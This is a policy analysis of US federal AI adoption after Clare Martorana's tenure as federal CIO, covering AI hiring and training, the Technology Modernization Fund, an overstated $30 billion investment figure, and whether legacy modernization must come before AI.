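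Pairing new technical staff with experienced colleagues suits AI work well. A new data scientist might train a model on ten years of benefit decisions without knowing that the rules changed halfway through. A colleague who had handled claims throughout would know, but might not think to mention it unless the two worked side by side.

The administration had promised to hire 100 AI professionals by summer 2024, according to the same interview. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) counts at least 172 hires by March 31, three days before the interview came out. That count covers "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which include lawyers, program managers and recruiters as well as people who build models. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and still reported needing more than 350 others, so the pledge was small compared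 with the need.

OMB's impact report gives over 4,800 training participants in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024, when the courses covered buying AI, leading AI projects and the technology itself. The 2024 figure counts people who registered, and the report doesn't include how many attended. It also gives a 95 percent rise in registrations, although 14,000 is nearly three times 4,800. These figures can both be right only if they count different things. A 95 percent rise would mean about 7,200 registrations in 2023, so the 4,800 may be the people who attended that year.

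Participants gave the 2024 courses an average satisfaction rating of 92 percent, which is little evidence of whether they could then manage an AI project. Staff also have limited incentives to take such courses on top of their other work, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Martorana's successor, Greg Barbaccia, went further than she had by calling technical and AI competence "a must" for all federal employees (MeriTalk, *Federal CIO Says AI, Tech Skills to Become Core Competencies*).

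Agencies with little money have trouble hiring and training. On April 16, 2024, at an event the law firm Venable held in Washington, Martorana said the government's national laboratories could help agencies go "a little faster, farther". GovCIO Media put that remark directly before her question about a sandbox where agencies with little money could try generative AI, so she presumably meant the laboratories to host it. She gave no budget or date.

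The idea makes sense because the laboratories already have powerful computers and specialists, which an agency of 300 people can't afford for a trial. The agency's staff could test a chatbot there on invented case records, so no one would lose benefits if it failed. But the agency would still need money to run the tool after the trial.

GSA's USAi platform now gives agencies a shared place to experiment with AI, but small agencies remain far behind large ones. Brookings found that the 11 agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees that reported any AI in 2025 averaged five uses each, compared with 211 for large agencies. Some of that gap must come from the small agencies' narrower missions.

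Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes the mass firings and resignations of 2025, in which the government lost about 250,000 employees. President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that year to cut waste and modernize technology. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many recruits were still on probation and easier to dismiss. GSA lost 18F, its in-house digital team, and the White House turned the US Digital Service, where Martorana had started, into DOGE's home.

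It is unclear how many of the new AI recruits left. The cuts also reached people who had spent years getting agencies to accept new technology, so they weakened both groups in Martorana's pairs. The administration has since created the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. Brookings argues, much as Martorana does, that such recruits depend on career staff who know how an agency really works.

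Reported AI uses rose by 69 percent in 2025 while the workforce shrank, which counts against Martorana's argument. Agencies can evidently acquire AI with fewer people, but this doesn't show that they can use it well. Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the tools in full use for which agencies reported who the developer was, and someone in the agency has to be able to judge the contractors' work. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the information OMB requires on managing their risks. Possible reasons include thin staffing and weaker interest in the safeguards.

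### How the Technology Modernization Fund pays

Martorana asked for "consistent investment", saying, "You don't launch something once and then you're done." AI makes this harder because agencies start work on a federal budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, as Brookings points out, and have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), whose board she chaired, offers agencies a way around that timetable. An agency submits a proposal, and if the board approves it, the agency signs an agreement with GSA on how it will use the money and how much it will repay. The money arrives in portions as the project meets its milestones, according to the fund's *2024 Annual Report*, so a failing project need not receive the full amount.

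In her farewell interview in January 2025, Martorana told Global Government Forum that the fund's experts questioned proposals "like we're spending our own money" and checked that the team could deliver. An agency without capable staff would therefore struggle to get the money as well. After reading hundreds of proposals, her office could see where several agencies were working on the same problem, and it put those teams in touch.

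In February 2024 the fund called for proposals for AI projects. Those for $6 million or less that would take no more than 18 months got a quicker review, and every proposal needed a plan for testing with users and limiting risks. Martorana said in GSA's announcement that government must "harness the power of AI for good" and also protect the public from its potential harms.

The best-known awards were too big for the quick review. The State Department got $18.2 million for generative AI, and the US AI Safety Institute got $10 million that July. The fund counts $51 million of its fiscal 2024 investments as AI. Brookings credits all of it to the call, but some of it probably predates the call. The total may well include part of a $45.5 million award to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which uses AI to review evidence. Federal News Network reported that this award was made the month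 before the call.

The AI Safety Institute award was meant to help every agency. According to GSA, agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and the institute would build tests and tools they could share. That fits Martorana's dislike of duplicated work, but the award was odd for a fund that Congress created to deal with aging systems. In the same release, she described the board's focus as speeding up "legacy technology modernization". The project that best fits that description, an update to a 15-year-old data portal for nuclear emergencies, got $3.8 million.

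GSA predicted that the institute's work would save the government billions of dollars. The fund's savings so far are much smaller. *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 24 projects were expected to save $1.06 billion in all and had saved $13.5 million by June 2025. Nearly all the rest is due in fiscal 2027 or later, so it is too early to call this a failure. But four of the six finished projects that GAO could check had missed their targets. Agencies had also cancelled seven of the fund's 68 projects. That is not necessarily a bad sign, since paying in stages is supposed to make it cheaper to stop.

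Repayment is a bigger problem for AI because a tool that makes decisions more accurate may not save money, and the agency then has to repay from its ordinary budget. From February 2024, GSA asked for at least half the money back, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment. Brookings reports that uncertainty over repayment may discourage agencies from applying, and that the fund has been criticized for its paperwork.

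The fund has not had steady support either. Its legal authority lapsed in December 2025, which stopped new investments, as Nextgov's *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September* (2026) reported. Congress extended it to the end of September 2026, and then only to December 11. The fund had money throughout. *TMF wants to 'experiment' with its own AI model* (Will, 2026) reported that in August its acting director, Jessie Posilkin, expected to have $200 million for the next year even without new appropriations, largely from repayments. An agency planning a two-year AI project needs to know that the fund will still be allowed to spend.

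### The $30 billion figure

The AI chapter of OMB's impact report credits the administration with "groundbreaking investments in AI", including $30 billion for federal use of it. According to the chapter, $70 million of this was for carrying out M-24-10 and $32 million was for building up AI talent.

The total is almost certainly ten times too high. The White House's *The President’s Budget Advances President Biden’s Unity Agenda* (2024), a summary of the fiscal 2025 budget, gives the same $70 million and $32 million figures but a total of "over $3 billion". Civilian agencies' entire IT request for that year was $75.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration requests $3B for federal AI application development, procurement and integration*, and AI would not have taken 40 percent of it. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, put that year's request for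 AI research at $3.3 billion. Even with no overlap, the two AI figures would add up to less than $7 billion.

The correct amount was also only a request to Congress, so calling it "investments" was inaccurate. None of these documents shows how much Congress approved or how much agencies then spent. The chapter is unsigned, and there is no record of Martorana using the number herself.

### Old systems and the children chasing the ball

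Martorana complained that back-end work on agencies' old computer systems gets "a little bit of the short end of the stick" because people want to invest in "the new fancy things". Some of these systems are 50 years old and still run every day. Speaking in London, she called that "brilliant" but said agencies need to move the systems to a modern environment where they can patch them and add stronger login checks.

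About 80 percent of federal IT spending goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO, and many of them are outdated. Martorana's complaint still holds, because that money keeps the systems running without replacing them. High upkeep costs also leave less money for the replacements that would reduce those costs.

Later in the interview she compared people drawn to new technology to small children playing football, who "all run after the ball". She recommended setting a strategy and keeping to it. She made the comparison just after talking about quantum computing and did not apply it to agencies' AI projects. It would fit some of those projects, but her own fund was also encouraging agencies to pursue AI through an open call for proposals at the time.

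In her farewell interview, Martorana said that the public wants government to change how it deals with them, and that the first step is "modernising the basic operating environment" agencies run on. She was talking about public services as a whole, but her point implies that agencies should fix old systems before they add AI tools.

### Whether modernization has to come first

In its July 2026 call for AI projects, the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) similarly warned that many agencies' legacy technology was not ready to use commercial AI safely or to best effect. Some data lacks the structure or context that AI needs. For example, a claims database might record a case as "status 7", and only a few longtime employees would know what that means. Many agencies' case and payment systems are also not ready for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

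But the call had separate tracks for preparing data and systems, piloting new tools and putting AI into wide use, and an agency could apply for any of them without having to follow Martorana's sequence.

The State Department could evidently use AI to read and summarize documents before modernizing its old systems, but those systems became an obstacle once it wanted AI to work across them. Its 2024 award brought generative AI to the department's networks, where staff could use it to draw on diplomatic cables and trade analyses. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported that, two years later, the fund's website said employees "still lack a way to connect the systems" they needed for their work. State then received another $17.3 million, partly so that employees could build AI agents.

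The largest of the four awards in that round, $52.3 million of the $83.4 million total, will go to the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center to replace a "high risk" payroll system that serves hundreds of thousands of federal employees. The new platform will be built around AI, so in this case modernizing and adopting AI are one project. The work is urgent partly because fewer and fewer programmers know the old code.

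That shortage is also the best argument against a strict order. An AI model can read old code, describe the rules in it and draft a modern version. Engineers can then run both versions on past pay periods and look into every difference. An agency that waited until it had modernized before using AI would give up this help just when it needed it most. (The fund's description doesn't say whether the payroll project will use AI in this way.)

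Posilkin said in August 2026 that AI could help government work through its backlog of legacy technology faster, but that agencies would still need skilled engineers and program managers who understand how sensitive the data is. "AI cannot solve for any of that," she said, according to Will. This is a manager's judgment, and better models may take over more of the engineering. But someone at the agency still has to know, for example, whether a payroll program treats one group of workers differently by mistake or because the law requires it.

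Martorana's list also leaves out some obstacles. Brookings interviewed technologists across eight agencies and gives as much weight to cautious management, slow procurement and public distrust of AI as to staff and money. Martorana had noticed that agencies differ in how much risk they will accept, but she did not list this as a condition. An agency with good engineers, a grant and new servers can still face delays because its security approval is based on an assessment at one point in time. A major change to the system typically requires another assessment, and AI products change often.
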